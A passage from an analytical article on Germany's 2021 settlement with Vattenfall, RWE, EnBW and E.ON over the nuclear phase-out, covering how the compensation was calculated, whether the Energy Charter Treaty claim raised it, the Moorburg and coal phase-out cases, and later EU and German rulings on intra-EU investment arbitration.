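| Share of what was left in August 2011 | 44,122.555 | 7,333.113 | 51,455.668 |
| Already transferred to Brokdorf for Vattenfall's stake there | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
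| Still to be transferred to Brokdorf for the same stake | −1,100 | 0 | −1,100 |
| Sold to PreussenElektra | −13,000 | 0 | −13,000 |
| Remaining | 28,022.555 | 7,333.113 | 35,355.668 |

Since 2019, E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra had bought electricity rights for 39,000 GWh from Krümmel for its reactors. Under the division, the contract treats 37,000 GWh of this as PreussenElektra's own share. The transfers stood, but the Krümmel partnership had to repay the purchase price for all 39,000 GWh, without interest. Vattenfall owned half of that partnership, so it presumably bore about half the cost. Its gain from the settlement was smaller than the headline figure by that amount.

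PreussenElektra also took over the rest of its share, about 7,100 GWh from Krümmel and 3,700 GWh from Brunsbüttel, free of charge.

### Vattenfall's 1.425 billion

Germany paid the full price for the 35,356 GWh that Vattenfall could neither use nor sell:

35,355,668 MWh × 33.22 euros = about 1,174.5 million euros

PreussenElektra bought the 13,000 GWh for 13.92 euros per MWh, or 181 million euros. It had refused to pay more, and Vattenfall had refused to accept less. To bring Vattenfall up to 33.22 euros on this part as well, the state added the difference:

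13,000,000 MWh × 19.30 euros = 250.9 million euros

These payments total 1,425.4 million euros. *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, the Bundesumweltministerium's two-page summary of the deal, adds E.ON's 181 million and puts Vattenfall's total at 1,606 million. The sale did not change what Vattenfall received per MWh, but it saved the taxpayer 181 million euros, because the state would otherwise have paid the full price for those volumes too.

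The contract includes a smaller arrangement of the same kind for EnBW. EnBW's reactor Neckarwestheim 2 might need up to 2,000 GWh more near the end of its life. Because this was uncertain, Germany compensated Vattenfall for the 2,000 GWh in full. If EnBW used them, it would pay the state 13.92 euros per MWh, up to a total of about 28 million euros. The law barred owners from transferring the other volumes for which the state had paid full compensation, so that they could not also sell them.

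### The other three utilities

Under the same formula, RWE's share was 860.4 million euros, for 25,900 GWh from Mülheim-Kärlich that it could not use in its own reactors.

The payments for wasted investments were lump sums. EnBW, E.ON and RWE had asked for about 280 million euros under the 2018 law, and they received 142.5 million. The claims concerned six reactors, none of them Vattenfall's. Vattenfall had told the arbitrators that it spent about 700 million euros on Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, but it received nothing for wasted investments.

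| Paid by Germany (million euros) | Unused volumes | Wasted investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The exact total in the bill is 2,428,313,302 euros. Higher figures usually refer to something else. AFP's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear exit* (2021) converted the sum into 2.9 billion dollars. Adding E.ON's payment to Vattenfall, which was not public money, gives 2.6 billion euros.

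*Die Schlussrechnung* (2021), a German economic commentary, points out that less than 6 per cent of the total pays for the government's change of course in 2010 and 2011, by compensating owners for investments that the extension of plant lifetimes had encouraged. The rest compensates them for electricity volumes allocated in 2002, which they could have used if the 13th Amendment had not added closing dates.

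### Where the 33.22 euros came from

The government and the utilities had disagreed about the method, and the Constitutional Court had not prescribed one. They settled on the profit that a typical generator could have made from the missing electricity. According to the BMU report, the calculation went like this:

1. Take an average electricity price per MWh, assuming that a power station sells part of its output on the spot market and part in advance.
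2. Subtract costs per MWh, using data from one nuclear plant in operation.
3. Work out the yearly cash surplus after tax, adding back expenses that involve no payment, such as depreciation.
4. Convert the yearly surpluses into a single present value. This came to 23.25 euros per MWh.
5. Allow for the tax the companies would owe on the compensation, at a typical rate of 30 per cent: 23.25 ÷ 0.70 = about 33.22 euros.

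The price also settled any claim to interest for the ten years since 2011. The auditing firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found it consistent and the result appropriate.

In *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen*, Irrek (2021), a professor of energy management at Hochschule Ruhr West, roughly estimated a figure less than half the agreed price of 33.22 euros per MWh. Irrek took an average electricity price of 43.11 euros per MWh, based on market data from August 2011 to the end of 2022, and subtracted costs of 27.52 euros, derived from Brokdorf's published accounts for 2011 to 2016. That left a surplus of 15.59 euros before tax. Two other ways of counting costs gave between 13.73 and 24.47 euros, still well below the agreed price.

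A great deal of money depended on this. At 15.59 euros, Germany would have paid Vattenfall and RWE about 1.3 billion euros less.

The electricity price probably doesn't explain the gap. The ministry said its figure matched very long-term averages, and Irrek's was also a long-term average. The government more likely assumed lower costs or added more for interest, but it had not published the numbers when Irrek wrote. The government's descriptions of the method also differ a little. The bill refers to electricity prices from 2019 onwards minus full costs, while the ministry's report adds back depreciation and changes in provisions, which would normally produce a higher surplus.

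Irrek's estimate has weaknesses of its own. It uses simple averages and leaves out interest on profits the owners should have earned years earlier. Its cost figures come from years when Germany charged the nuclear fuel tax, which the operators later got back. If Brokdorf's accounts included the tax as a cost, they overstated the cost of generation. On the other hand, Irrek reduced the costs by Brokdorf's net interest income. Without that deduction, the surplus would have been only about 7 euros.

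The government's best argument for a high price was equal treatment. E.ON and EnBW could generate their 2002 volumes and keep the profit, so Vattenfall and RWE should receive the same profit in cash. That is a fair reading of the Court's complaint, but the comparison was generous to Vattenfall and RWE because the cost data came from a working reactor. Krümmel had run for two weeks in the four years before its closure, and RWE had been dismantling Mülheim-Kärlich since 2004. Irrek remarks that the compensation apparently did not depend on whether Krümmel and Brunsbüttel could have generated the electricity safely.

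The 13.92 euros that E.ON's subsidiary paid is close to Irrek's estimate. The Constitutional Court had already found that E.ON could largely dictate terms to Vattenfall, so the price is better evidence of the volumes' minimum value than of their market value.

Irrek also notes that the Court's 2020 ruling criticised only the conditions and limits attached to the compensation, not its level. Since the Court did not require full value, a lower price might have been constitutional too. The ministry maintained that 33.22 euros stayed within what the constitution required. Vattenfall thought the price was on the low side, calling the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions" in its *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021).

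### What the utilities gave up

In return, the four utilities gave up all claims under German, EU or international law connected with the 13th and 16th Amendments, including claims they did not yet know of. They also promised not to challenge the settlement law or the contract. They could still sue to enforce the contract, contest their tax bills and exercise their other rights under nuclear law.

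Vattenfall had to end the ICSID case and several others, including a suit against Germany in a higher administrative court, a complaint to the European Commission and a case in Cologne in which a law firm was the formal claimant. E.ON's subsidiary had to drop its own case against Germany and its Hamburg suit against Vattenfall over Krümmel's volumes.

In a separate clause on investment arbitration, Germany repeats its intra-EU objection and the utilities record that they disagree. The utilities nevertheless agreed not to bring an investment claim over the contract or the settlement law, and to stop their subsidiaries from doing so. A company that broke this promise would lose its compensation and have to repay what it had received, with interest.

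Germany also protected itself in case the deal collapsed. On 4 March 2021, the day before the government announced the agreement, the tribunal had ordered Vattenfall to hand over documents. Under the contract, Vattenfall could restart the arbitration only after obeying that order in full.

The settlement left each side to bear its own costs of the arbitration. Germany's had reached 25.5 million euros by the end of April 2021, according to the ministry:

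| Germany's arbitration costs | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10.7 |
| Forensic accountants | 8.8 |
| Government staff | 2.5 |
| Expert reports | 1.9 |
| Tribunal costs | 1.1 |
| Data management, copying, translation and other costs | 0.5 |

Years of argument over valuations help explain why Germany spent almost as much on accountants as on lawyers. It spent the most in 2016 and 2020, when the two main hearings took place. The whole bill was less than 2 per cent of what Germany paid Vattenfall.

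### Parliament and the state aid check

Three ministries signed the contract before they had a law authorising them to do so. The environment minister, Schulze (2021), explained in a letter to the upper house that the 18th Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act would provide the authority and the payments, and that the contract would take effect on the same day as the amendment, planned for 31 October 2021. Parliament could in theory have changed the terms, but substantial changes would have required the parties to renegotiate, with the duty to end the lawsuits suspended in the meantime. Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 10 June, as the Bundestag's *Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021) records.

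The other obstacle was EU law, which restricts state aid, meaning public money that favours particular companies and could distort competition. A government must normally notify the European Commission before granting such aid. Compensation that a state already owes does not count as state aid, because it makes up for a loss and gives the company no advantage. The government relied on an EU court precedent, *Asteris*, for this distinction.

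According to the German government, the Commission confirmed that Germany did not have to formally notify it of the payments if the new law met the Constitutional Court's requirements and went no further. The government itself had to judge whether 33.22 euros met that condition, and it had a strong reason to say that it did, since any excess might have been unlawful aid.

Germany appears to have gone ahead on that basis without a formal approval decision, and there is no sign that the Commission later ruled against the payments. Under the law and the contract, if the Commission or an EU court finally found that the compensation was unlawful aid, Germany would have to recover it with interest. The parties would then have to agree on a lawful replacement as close as possible to the original. If they failed within six months, the utilities could go to the German courts. Vattenfall took on some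 risk when it ended its arbitration, because it could not simply revive the case.

### When the money arrived

Germany had to pay each company one month after the law took effect, provided the company had already taken the steps needed to end its lawsuits. This explains why Vattenfall asked the tribunal to discontinue the case on 1 November 2021, the day after the planned start date. The contract allowed payment only into accounts in Germany, where the tax authorities could reach the money. If Vattenfall paid tax at the 30 per cent rate assumed in the calculation, it kept about 1 billion of its 1.425 billion euros.

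Vattenfall recorded the compensation in its cash flow for the fourth quarter of 2021. Its *Year-End Report 2021* puts the effect on the year's results at 12.5 billion Swedish kronor, about a quarter of the company's profit of 48 billion. The board took this and other large one-off gains into account when it proposed a dividend of 23.4 billion kronor to Vattenfall's owner, the Swedish state.

German spot electricity prices averaged 178.90 euros per MWh in that quarter, up from 38.80 a year earlier. The parties had fixed their price in March, before most of that rise. E.ON had paid 13.92 euros per MWh for the right to generate 13,000 GWh, although its gain depended on how much of the output it had sold in advance.

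## Did the treaty claim change what Germany did or paid?

Vattenfall's claim did not keep any reactor open. It may have raised the sum that Germany paid, but the Constitutional Court had already ordered Germany to compensate the utilities for their losses, and a single contract settled both the treaty claim and that compensation. An earlier treaty claim by Vattenfall, over a coal plant in Hamburg, had a clearer effect, because the city rewrote a permit to end the case.

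Critics of investment arbitration worry about regulatory chill, in which a government weakens, delays or drops a measure because it fears a treaty claim. *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a bulletin article from the French central bank (Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, 2026), applies the idea to climate policy. States that want to burn less fossil fuel may have to end contracts with energy companies, and the risk of having to compensate foreign owners can deter them.

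A treaty claim can affect whether a government acts, what its measure contains, or how much the measure costs, and each effect needs separate evidence. A government that closes a plant on schedule but overpays the owner has wasted public money without changing its policy. The expense may still discourage that government, or another, from taking further measures.

### The closing dates

Parliament passed the 13th Amendment almost a year before Vattenfall filed its claim at ICSID, so only the expectation of a claim could have influenced the law. The government had good reason to expect one. Vattenfall had already sued Germany under the ECT in 2009, and that case formally ended on 11 March 2011, the day of the tsunami at Fukushima. According to Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, the company then spent several months threatening to seek compensation for the nuclear phase-out. Germany nevertheless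 closed Krümmel and Brunsbüttel immediately and offered the owners no compensation.

Germany also kept its closing dates through nine years of arbitration. After the Constitutional Court's 2016 judgment, the government refused to let reactors run longer, although doing so could also have helped settle the treaty claim by allowing Vattenfall to use more of its electricity volumes at Brokdorf. The preamble to the settlement contract, printed by the Bundestag, confirms that the last reactors had to close by 31 December 2022.

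Parliament later let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The arbitration had been over for a year by then.

### Vattenfall and RWE

RWE is the best comparison for judging whether the treaty claim raised the amount Germany paid. As a German company, it could not use the ECT against Germany, but it had won in the Constitutional Court on the same point as Vattenfall.

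| | Vattenfall | RWE |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty claim over the phase-out | Pending since 2012 | None |
| Price for volumes it could not use | 33.22 euros per MWh | 33.22 euros per MWh |
| State top-up on volumes sold to E.ON's subsidiary | 250.9 million euros | None |
| Payment for wasted investments | None | 20 million euros |
| Gave up treaty claims in the contract | Yes | Yes |

Germany paid both companies the same price per MWh. This is evidence that it did not pay Vattenfall extra to drop the arbitration, since a higher price would have been the obvious way to do so.

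The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because the two prices were not independent. The Constitutional Court had objected to unequal treatment of the utilities, and the contract presents 33.22 euros per MWh as the amount that removes it. Germany could hardly have offered Vattenfall 33 euros and RWE 20. If the arbitration pushed up Vattenfall's price, it probably pushed up RWE's too, and comparing the two would not reveal the effect. Raising both prices to settle with Vattenfall would have been expensive, since each extra euro per MWh cost Germany about 74 million euros, of which 26 million went to RWE.

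Only Vattenfall received a top-up, which made up more than a sixth of what Germany paid the company. The 2018 law had offered nothing for volumes already sold, so the contract was more generous in this respect.

But German law alone can explain the top-up. It protected Vattenfall from having to accept a bad offer, a risk the Constitutional Court had criticised in the 2018 law, and the top-up cost Germany less than full compensation would have.

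Even so, a claim for several billion euros must have been worth something to Germany to end, and even a doubtful one can have a high settlement value. Suppose, with invented figures, that German law alone would have required a payment of 1 billion euros to Vattenfall, and that a successful treaty claim would have raised the total to 3 billion. If Vattenfall had a one in three chance of winning, and an even chance of collecting the money after that, the claim added this much to Germany's expected costs:

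(3 − 1) × 1/3 × 1/2 = about 0.33 billion euros

A cautious government might have paid such a sum to be rid of the case, and saved some legal fees as well.

The settlement contract doesn't show whether the treaty claim changed what Germany did or paid. Its stated aim was a final "Rechtsfrieden", or legal peace, and it put no separate price on ending any of the disputes.

The government's earlier estimate doesn't show whether the treaty claim raised the payment either. In 2018 the government reportedly expected to pay all the utilities less than a billion euros, but in 2021 it paid 2.4 billion. Vattenfall's treaty claim was pending at both times. In between, the Constitutional Court ruled against Germany again, which strengthened the utilities' position under German law, and the arbitrators rejected Germany's intra-EU objection, which made the treaty claim a greater risk to Germany.

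Both sides attributed the payment to the German court rulings. According to *Coal ransom* (2022), a briefing by the German campaign group PowerShift, the government denied that the pending arbitration had increased the amount. Vattenfall described the deal as a conservative way of carrying out the rulings. Both had an interest in saying so, because under EU state aid rules Germany could safely pay only what it already owed, and admitting that it had paid extra to end the arbitration could have put the whole settlement at risk.

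### Boué's argument that Germany overpaid

Eleven days after the government announced the settlement, a lawyer at Curtis, Mallet-Prevost, Colt & Mosle called it a disgrace. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, accepted that it might appear reasonable at first, because Germany had twice failed to remove the arbitrators and, in his view, tribunals favour investors. But he thought Vattenfall could not have expected much more than 1.4 billion euros even if it had won, because investors usually inflate their claims. By that reasoning, Germany paid roughly what it would have owed if it had lost.

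Boué also thought that Vattenfall would probably never have collected an award. On 3 March 2021, two days before the announcement, Advocate General Szpunar had advised the EU court that EU law barred ECT arbitration between an investor from one member state and another member state. Boué compared Germany to someone who pays a ransom after learning that the kidnappers no longer have the hostage. He suspected a political motive, because the case was prominent in the debate about the ECT and a settlement let the government put off some difficult questions about the treaty.

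He was right about the direction of EU law, since the EU court adopted this view in September 2021. He could have added that the tribunal had still not decided whether Vattenfall's German companies could bring claims, which made a large award less certain.

Boué's argument has a serious gap because it leaves out the Constitutional Court. Germany would have owed Vattenfall compensation even if the arbitration had failed. His criticism therefore applies only to whatever Germany paid above that debt, and nobody has established the size of that excess. Irrek valued the volumes at less than half the agreed price, which suggests that the excess could have been large. But Irrek's figure would also mean that Germany overpaid RWE, which had no arbitration to give up.

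Boué also gave little weight to courts outside the EU, where Vattenfall could have tried to enforce an award under the ICSID Convention. In the calculation above, he in effect assumed that Vattenfall had no chance of collecting, but Germany's lawyers could not be sure of that in March 2021.

### The Moorburg power plant

Vattenfall's first treaty claim against Germany concerned a coal-fired power station it was building at Moorburg, on the Elbe in Hamburg. According to IISD, the city agreed a provisional contract with the company in 2007, despite public opposition. The contract set some limits on the plant's effects on the river but made them subject to the final permit. Hamburg let construction start that November. When it gave final approval in September 2008, it added restrictions to protect the river's volume, temperature and oxygen content.

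Vattenfall argued that the new conditions made the plant "unviable". In spring 2009 it claimed about 1.4 billion euros from Germany, which was responsible under the treaty for Hamburg's conduct. Hobér and Konrad, the lawyers who later argued the nuclear case, represented the two sides.

The parties suspended the case in March 2010 and signed a settlement on 25 August. At their request, the tribunal recorded it as an award, and ICSID published the text. The federal government signed the agreement, but the city had to make most of the concessions. Vattenfall would drop its claim once four things had happened:

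- Vattenfall and Hamburg had settled a parallel lawsuit over the water permit in the city's higher administrative court.
- Hamburg had issued a modified water permit that took effect immediately.
- Hamburg had released Vattenfall from its 2007 promises to lay district heating pipelines and to build and run a discharge cooler at the plant.
- Vattenfall had received certain other permits listed in the court settlement.

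The other permits evidently included one for a cooling tower. Vattenfall's board had decided on 24 August that the arbitration would end only when the company had a new water permit and permits for the tower. Either side could have restarted the case if Hamburg had not met the conditions by 31 March 2011, but the city met them by early February.

Vattenfall received no money under the agreement. Germany admitted no liability, and each side paid its own lawyers. The public learned little at first because Vattenfall declined to describe the terms in *Agreement reached in investment dispute on Moorburg plant in Germany* while the arbitration was still pending.

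Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann call the new permit "watered down". According to IISD's *A Sliver of Light in a Controversial Nuclear Power Arbitration*, Germany agreed to adapt its requirements on how far the plant could warm the Elbe. The award doesn't reproduce the modified permit, so it doesn't show how much the limits changed. The cooling tower suggests that Hamburg did not simply stop protecting the river. Vattenfall may have replaced one way of cooling the water with another that suited it better.

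Hamburg, too, faced pressure besides the treaty claim, because Vattenfall was fighting the permit in a German court and might have won concessions there. But according to PowerShift, which cites a television documentary, representatives of the city's government later said the high compensation demand had helped persuade them. No official has said anything similar about the nuclear settlement.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that Germany had breached EU environmental rules by approving the Moorburg coal plant, because its cooling system endangered protected fish (Clean Energy Wire, *EU court rules Hamburg Moorburg coal plant permit unlawful*, 2017). Part of the case concerned the earlier assessment of the plant's impact. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU rules against Germany in habitats case* quotes the complaint that the authorities had not considered the plant's effects on fish together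 with those of two hydroelectric projects at Geesthacht. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that the treaty settlement caused the breach. But it does make Vattenfall's original claim look weaker, since the company had demanded 1.4 billion euros on the grounds that the city was protecting the river too strictly.

Concessions were also easier to make over Moorburg than over the nuclear phase-out. A city authority can adjust the temperature limit in a permit without giving up the project or the principle of protecting the river. To satisfy Vattenfall over Krümmel, parliament would have had to reverse a popular law or pay compensation.

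### Waivers in the coal phase-out

The nuclear dispute may have had more influence on how Germany chose to end coal power. In 2020 it decided to close its coal-fired plants by 2038. For plants that burn lignite, or brown coal, the government negotiated a contract with the operators instead of relying on legislation alone. It promised 4.35 billion euros in compensation, 2.6 billion for RWE and 1.75 billion for LEAG, which runs mines and power stations in eastern Germany.

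In return, under section 24 of the contract, the companies waived any investment treaty claims over the coal phase-out. The economics ministry sent the contract to parliament in December 2020 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland*, 2021). The waiver names the ECT, and LEAG's owners also had to sign it. A company that breaches the waiver loses its group's compensation and may have to repay what it has received. The nuclear settlement of March 2021 contained a waiver in almost the same words.

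There is direct evidence that fear of arbitration influenced the government. PowerShift quotes an October 2019 assessment in which the economics ministry warned the Chancellery that ending coal by regulation would probably increase the risk of lawsuits. Companies could be expected to seek international arbitration as well as sue in German courts, the ministry said. It cited the German utility Uniper's threat to sue the Netherlands over the Dutch coal exit.

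The ministry later acknowledged that the waiver had "certainly played a role in the compensation discussion", but said it was not the only deciding factor. The companies evidently thought the waiver mattered too. In a draft from June 2020, LEAG wanted to delete an extended version of the waiver and RWE tried to exempt its shareholders, but both failed.

PowerShift goes further and argues that the waiver explains most of LEAG's compensation. It relies on a study that Ember, a climate think tank, did for Greenpeace. Ember used the government's formula but replaced assumptions it considered too favourable to the companies, and calculated a maximum of 343 million euros for both companies, including 189 million for LEAG. PowerShift adds 35 million for LEAG's extra mine restoration costs and finds no plausible explanation for the remaining 1.526 billion.

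That doesn't prove that the treaty accounts for the gap. LEAG had foreign owners who could use the ECT, the Czech group EPH and the investment fund PPF, while RWE could have sued Germany only by some indirect route, such as a foreign subsidiary. If treaty rights had driven the price, LEAG should have done better than RWE. By Ember's standard, it did worse:

| Million euros | LEAG | RWE |
|---|---|---|
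| Agreed compensation | 1,750 | 2,600 |
| Ember's maximum | 189 | 154 |
| Agreed sum as a multiple of Ember's maximum | 9 | 17 |

Another think tank, the Öko-Institut, was more critical of LEAG's payment because the contract barely brought forward the closure of LEAG's plants. Its view fits PowerShift's argument better. But the companies gave up nearly all their rights to sue in German courts over the closures, and the Constitutional Court had shown in 2016 that such lawsuits could succeed. The government also had political reasons to be generous to mining regions that were about to lose jobs.

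A government-appointed commission on coal recommended an agreement with the lignite operators in January 2019, nine months before the ministry's warning, so the idea of a negotiated exit did not come only from fear of arbitration.

Using a contract did affect the content of the policy, because the contract limits later governments. They can bring closures planned for after 2030 forward by up to three years without extra compensation, but only if they decide at least five years in advance. The companies can demand new terms if a government brings closures forward in any other way or introduces a carbon price specifically for lignite, but not if carbon prices rise for everyone.

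Germany used auctions and legislation to phase out hard coal plants despite the threat of arbitration. The Swiss utility AET filed a treaty claim in October 2023, according to Alliance Sud's *Gefährlicher Präzedenzfall*. Flues writes in *Konzernklagen stoppen* that AET wants compensation for revenue its plant might have earned until 2053, eight years after Germany's deadline for climate neutrality.

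### How common is regulatory chill?

These German cases show why regulatory chill is hard to measure. If the threat of arbitration leads a government to drop a plan before announcing it, researchers may find no evidence of it. Officials who soften a measure usually have other reasons too, such as a domestic lawsuit or pressure from industry.

Most of the research therefore consists of case studies. These can show how a threat reached the officials who made a decision, as the ministry's 2019 assessment does, but not how often this happens, especially if researchers choose cases in which they already suspect it. Statistical comparisons can mislead because governments that regulate a great deal give investors more to sue over. The countries with the most claims may also have the strictest rules, even if each claim makes them a little more cautious.

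The number of claims and the sums at stake show how much governments might have to pay, but they are poor evidence that the threat of claims deters governments from acting, because investors usually sue over measures already taken. Campaigners often cite such figures. PowerShift counted more than 142 claims under the ECT by 2022, and cites research that valued the fossil fuel infrastructure protected by the treaty in the EU, Britain and Switzerland at 344.6 billion euros. Flues reports more than 28 cases over sanctions against Russian companies and oligarchs, with over 60 billion dollars claimed or threatened.

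Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher (2025), in *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, argue more cautiously that the threat of further cases "could deter governments", particularly in the global South. Iberrakene and colleagues also worry about emerging economies, which already need a lot of finance for their energy transition. Germany is a poor test of that concern because it could afford to spend 25.5 million euros defending one case, and the whole nuclear settlement came to less than one per cent of a year's federal spending. A poorer state facing a similar claim might well have given in sooner.

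A claim can also influence governments that are not part of the case. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, warned that fossil fuel companies could copy the tobacco industry and sue one country to make others hesitate, without needing to win. The German ministry's assessment is a small example, since officials cited a threat against the Netherlands. The Dutch still went ahead with their coal law, and Uniper sued.

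*Thawing the “Regulatory Chill” Effects of ISDS Claims* proposes that tribunals could reduce the problem by using established doctrines of customary international law to affirm a state's right to regulate on climate change. Clearer rulings would help governments know in advance whether they will have to pay. But a doctrine offers little reassurance while its limits are uncertain, and Germany spent nine years in arbitration without finding out whether the police powers doctrine covered the closure of a reactor.

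## What did the case change in Europe's investment treaties?

Vattenfall's claim did not change the dates for closing Germany's nuclear plants, but it helped to turn many Germans against the kind of treaty that allowed it. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023. Since June 2026, an agreement between EU governments has ruled out treaty claims between Sweden and Germany. But Swiss and Japanese investors, among others, can still sue Germany until 2043, and American courts have been enforcing awards that EU law forbids.

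### The argument over TTIP and CETA

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in July 2013, fourteen months after Vattenfall filed its case at ICSID. The EU was also finishing a trade agreement with Canada (CETA). Both agreements were to let foreign investors take governments to arbitration.

Most Germans had never had reason to think about such clauses. Germany had signed the world's first bilateral investment treaty, with Pakistan, in 1959, and had made more than a hundred since, mainly to protect German companies abroad. The Vattenfall case showed that a foreign company could use the same kind of protection against Germany, over a law that parliament had passed by a large majority.

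Campaign groups made the Vattenfall case one of their main examples against TTIP. They argued that the agreement would let thousands of American companies demand billions from taxpayers over democratic decisions, as Vattenfall was doing, and take those claims to private arbitrators. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the case in a February 2015 newspaper article opposing a similar clause in a Pacific trade agreement.

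The German government also had doubts. In March 2014 the economics ministry told parliament that TTIP did not need investor-state arbitration because American investors already had enough protection in national courts. A European Commission consultation on the plan that year drew almost 150,000 replies, most of them through campaign websites. In October 2015 well over 100,000 people marched against the two agreements in Berlin. They had other grievances, such as food standards and the secrecy of the talks, so it is impossible to say how much of the opposition was due to the Vattenfall case.

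Vattenfall wanted money, and the phase-out went ahead, so campaigners had little basis for suggesting that a claim like this could overturn a law. They had better reason to complain about the cost and about E.ON being unable to bring the same claim over the same reactor.

Supporters of arbitration replied that investors need a neutral forum because a country's courts may favour its own government, though they usually had countries other than Germany in mind. For example, Deutsche Telekom won 93.3 million dollars under the treaty between Germany and India after an Indian state-owned company cancelled a contract, according to Freshfields' *Germany’s top court clarifies intra‑EU constraints vs extra‑EU stability* (2025). Because a treaty has to bind both sides, Germany could get this protection for its companies only by offering it to foreign investors. The argument is reasonable for a treaty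 with a country whose courts are slow or partial, but it was much less persuasive for TTIP and CETA because American and Canadian courts are neither.

Supporters also pointed out that investors lose more often than they win. By UNCTAD's count, states had won 37 per cent of the cases concluded by the end of 2014 and investors 25 per cent. But 28 per cent had ended in a settlement, which can cost a government a great deal. Both of Vattenfall's cases against Germany were settled, so neither counts as a win for the investor.

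The Constitutional Court's judgment of December 2016 gave supporters and critics of investment arbitration a further argument each. Supporters could say that Vattenfall's complaint was not the frivolous attack on democracy that some campaigners had described, while critics could reply that a German court had upheld it without the involvement of arbitrators.

### The investment court

The European Commission responded in September 2015 by proposing an investment court to replace arbitration in new agreements. Negotiators added the court to CETA in February 2016. They never added it to TTIP, because those talks stopped after the American election that November.

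CETA differs from the ECT on most of the points that Vattenfall and Germany argued about:

| | Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | CETA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three arbitrators, usually one chosen by each side | Three members of a standing panel of 15, assigned by rotation |
| Appeal | None | To a permanent appeal tribunal |
| Indirect expropriation | Not defined | Excludes non-discriminatory measures for public welfare unless they are manifestly excessive |
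| Fair and equitable treatment | Not defined | A list of breaches, such as manifest arbitrariness |
| Umbrella clause | Yes | No |
| Parallel case in national courts | Possible against Germany | The investor must drop it |
| Hearings | Closed at ICSID if either side objects | Open |

CETA also has an article on the right to regulate, under which a government does not breach the agreement merely by changing its laws in a way that disappoints an investor's expectations, including expectations of profit.

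A claim like Vattenfall's would have been harder to win under this text. The tribunal would have presumed that closing reactors for public safety was not expropriation, though Vattenfall could still have argued that closing Krümmel at once without compensation was manifestly excessive. The company could have relied on its expectations only if a specific promise had persuaded it to invest. The agreement of June 2000 might have qualified, but the 2010 extension probably would not have.

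CETA's rule on parallel cases would have made the biggest practical difference. To seek damages from the investment court, Vattenfall would have had to give up the constitutional complaint that led to its compensation.

Open hearings were the least disputed reform. CETA requires hearings to be open and pleadings to be published, except for confidential material. ICSID revised its rules in 2022 but still lets either side close a hearing, so openness there depends on the treaty or the parties.

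Many opponents still objected to the investment court because it would be open to foreign investors but not to domestic companies. The German judges' association said in February 2016 that it saw no legal basis or need for such a court. In October 2016, while lawyers were arguing the Vattenfall case in Washington, the parliament of Wallonia in Belgium held up the signing of CETA, partly over this issue. When most of the agreement took effect provisionally in September 2017, governments left out the investment court, which would have to wait until every EU member state had ratified the agreement.

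The EU's Court of Justice approved the design of the CETA tribunal in April 2019 because the tribunal may treat EU law only as a fact and may not question the level of public protection that a government has chosen. In the Vattenfall case, the second limit would have required a CETA tribunal to be careful with the presiding arbitrator's question about public fear of nuclear power.

The Commission wanted to go further and set up one court for many treaties. EU governments authorised it to negotiate the court's creation shortly after the Achmea judgment of 2018, as CMS's *In the Aftermath of Achmea* explains. But all these reforms applied to new agreements, so an investor from another ECT member could still sue Germany under the treaty's 1994 wording.

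### The Komstroy ruling

The EU court ruled on the ECT in *Moldova v Komstroy* on 2 September 2021, five months after Germany and the utilities had signed their settlement. A Ukrainian company had won an award against Moldova over electricity supplies, and the case reached the EU court only because the tribunal had sat in Paris. Although the dispute involved no EU investor, the judges used it to extend their Achmea ruling, holding that the ECT's arbitration clause does not apply when an investor from one EU state sues another EU state.

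The Vattenfall tribunal had decided the opposite in 2018. In October 2021 the EU court went further in *PL Holdings*, requiring member states to challenge the jurisdiction of tribunals in disputes of this kind. Waiting six years to object, as Germany did in the Vattenfall case, would now breach EU law.

### Three German decisions and a tribunal that carried on

German law gives governments an unusual way to challenge an arbitration. Under section 1032(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party can ask a court to declare an arbitration inadmissible before the tribunal is formed. Germany used this against Mainstream, an Irish wind power company that had gone to ICSID over changes to offshore wind farm rules. The Netherlands used it against two German companies, RWE and Uniper, which were claiming compensation for the Dutch ban on coal power.

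Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided all three cases on 27 July 2023 (Bundesgerichtshof, 2023). The judges accepted that an ICSID tribunal normally decides on its own jurisdiction and that national courts should not intervene once a case is registered, but they made an exception for disputes within the EU. They reasoned that German courts would have to check an award in such a dispute against EU law before enforcing it, so the courts could just as well make that check at the start. They declared the Mainstream and RWE arbitrations inadmissible. They refused a broader Dutch request to rule out any future ECT arbitration between the same parties, because no such case existed yet.

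Mainstream complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which on 31 July 2025 declined to hear the case. In 2020 the same court had found that the new wind power law unfairly left developers without compensation. Parliament then agreed to reimburse some of their costs, and the developers accepted that money (Federal Constitutional Court, 2025) and also sought damages at ICSID. Vattenfall had similarly used both the German courts and ICSID.

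The Constitutional Court did not fully endorse the earlier decision. Freshfields reports that the court saw "much to suggest" a tension with Germany's constitutional commitment to international law. The court also suggested that Germany could have met its EU obligations just by objecting before the tribunal.

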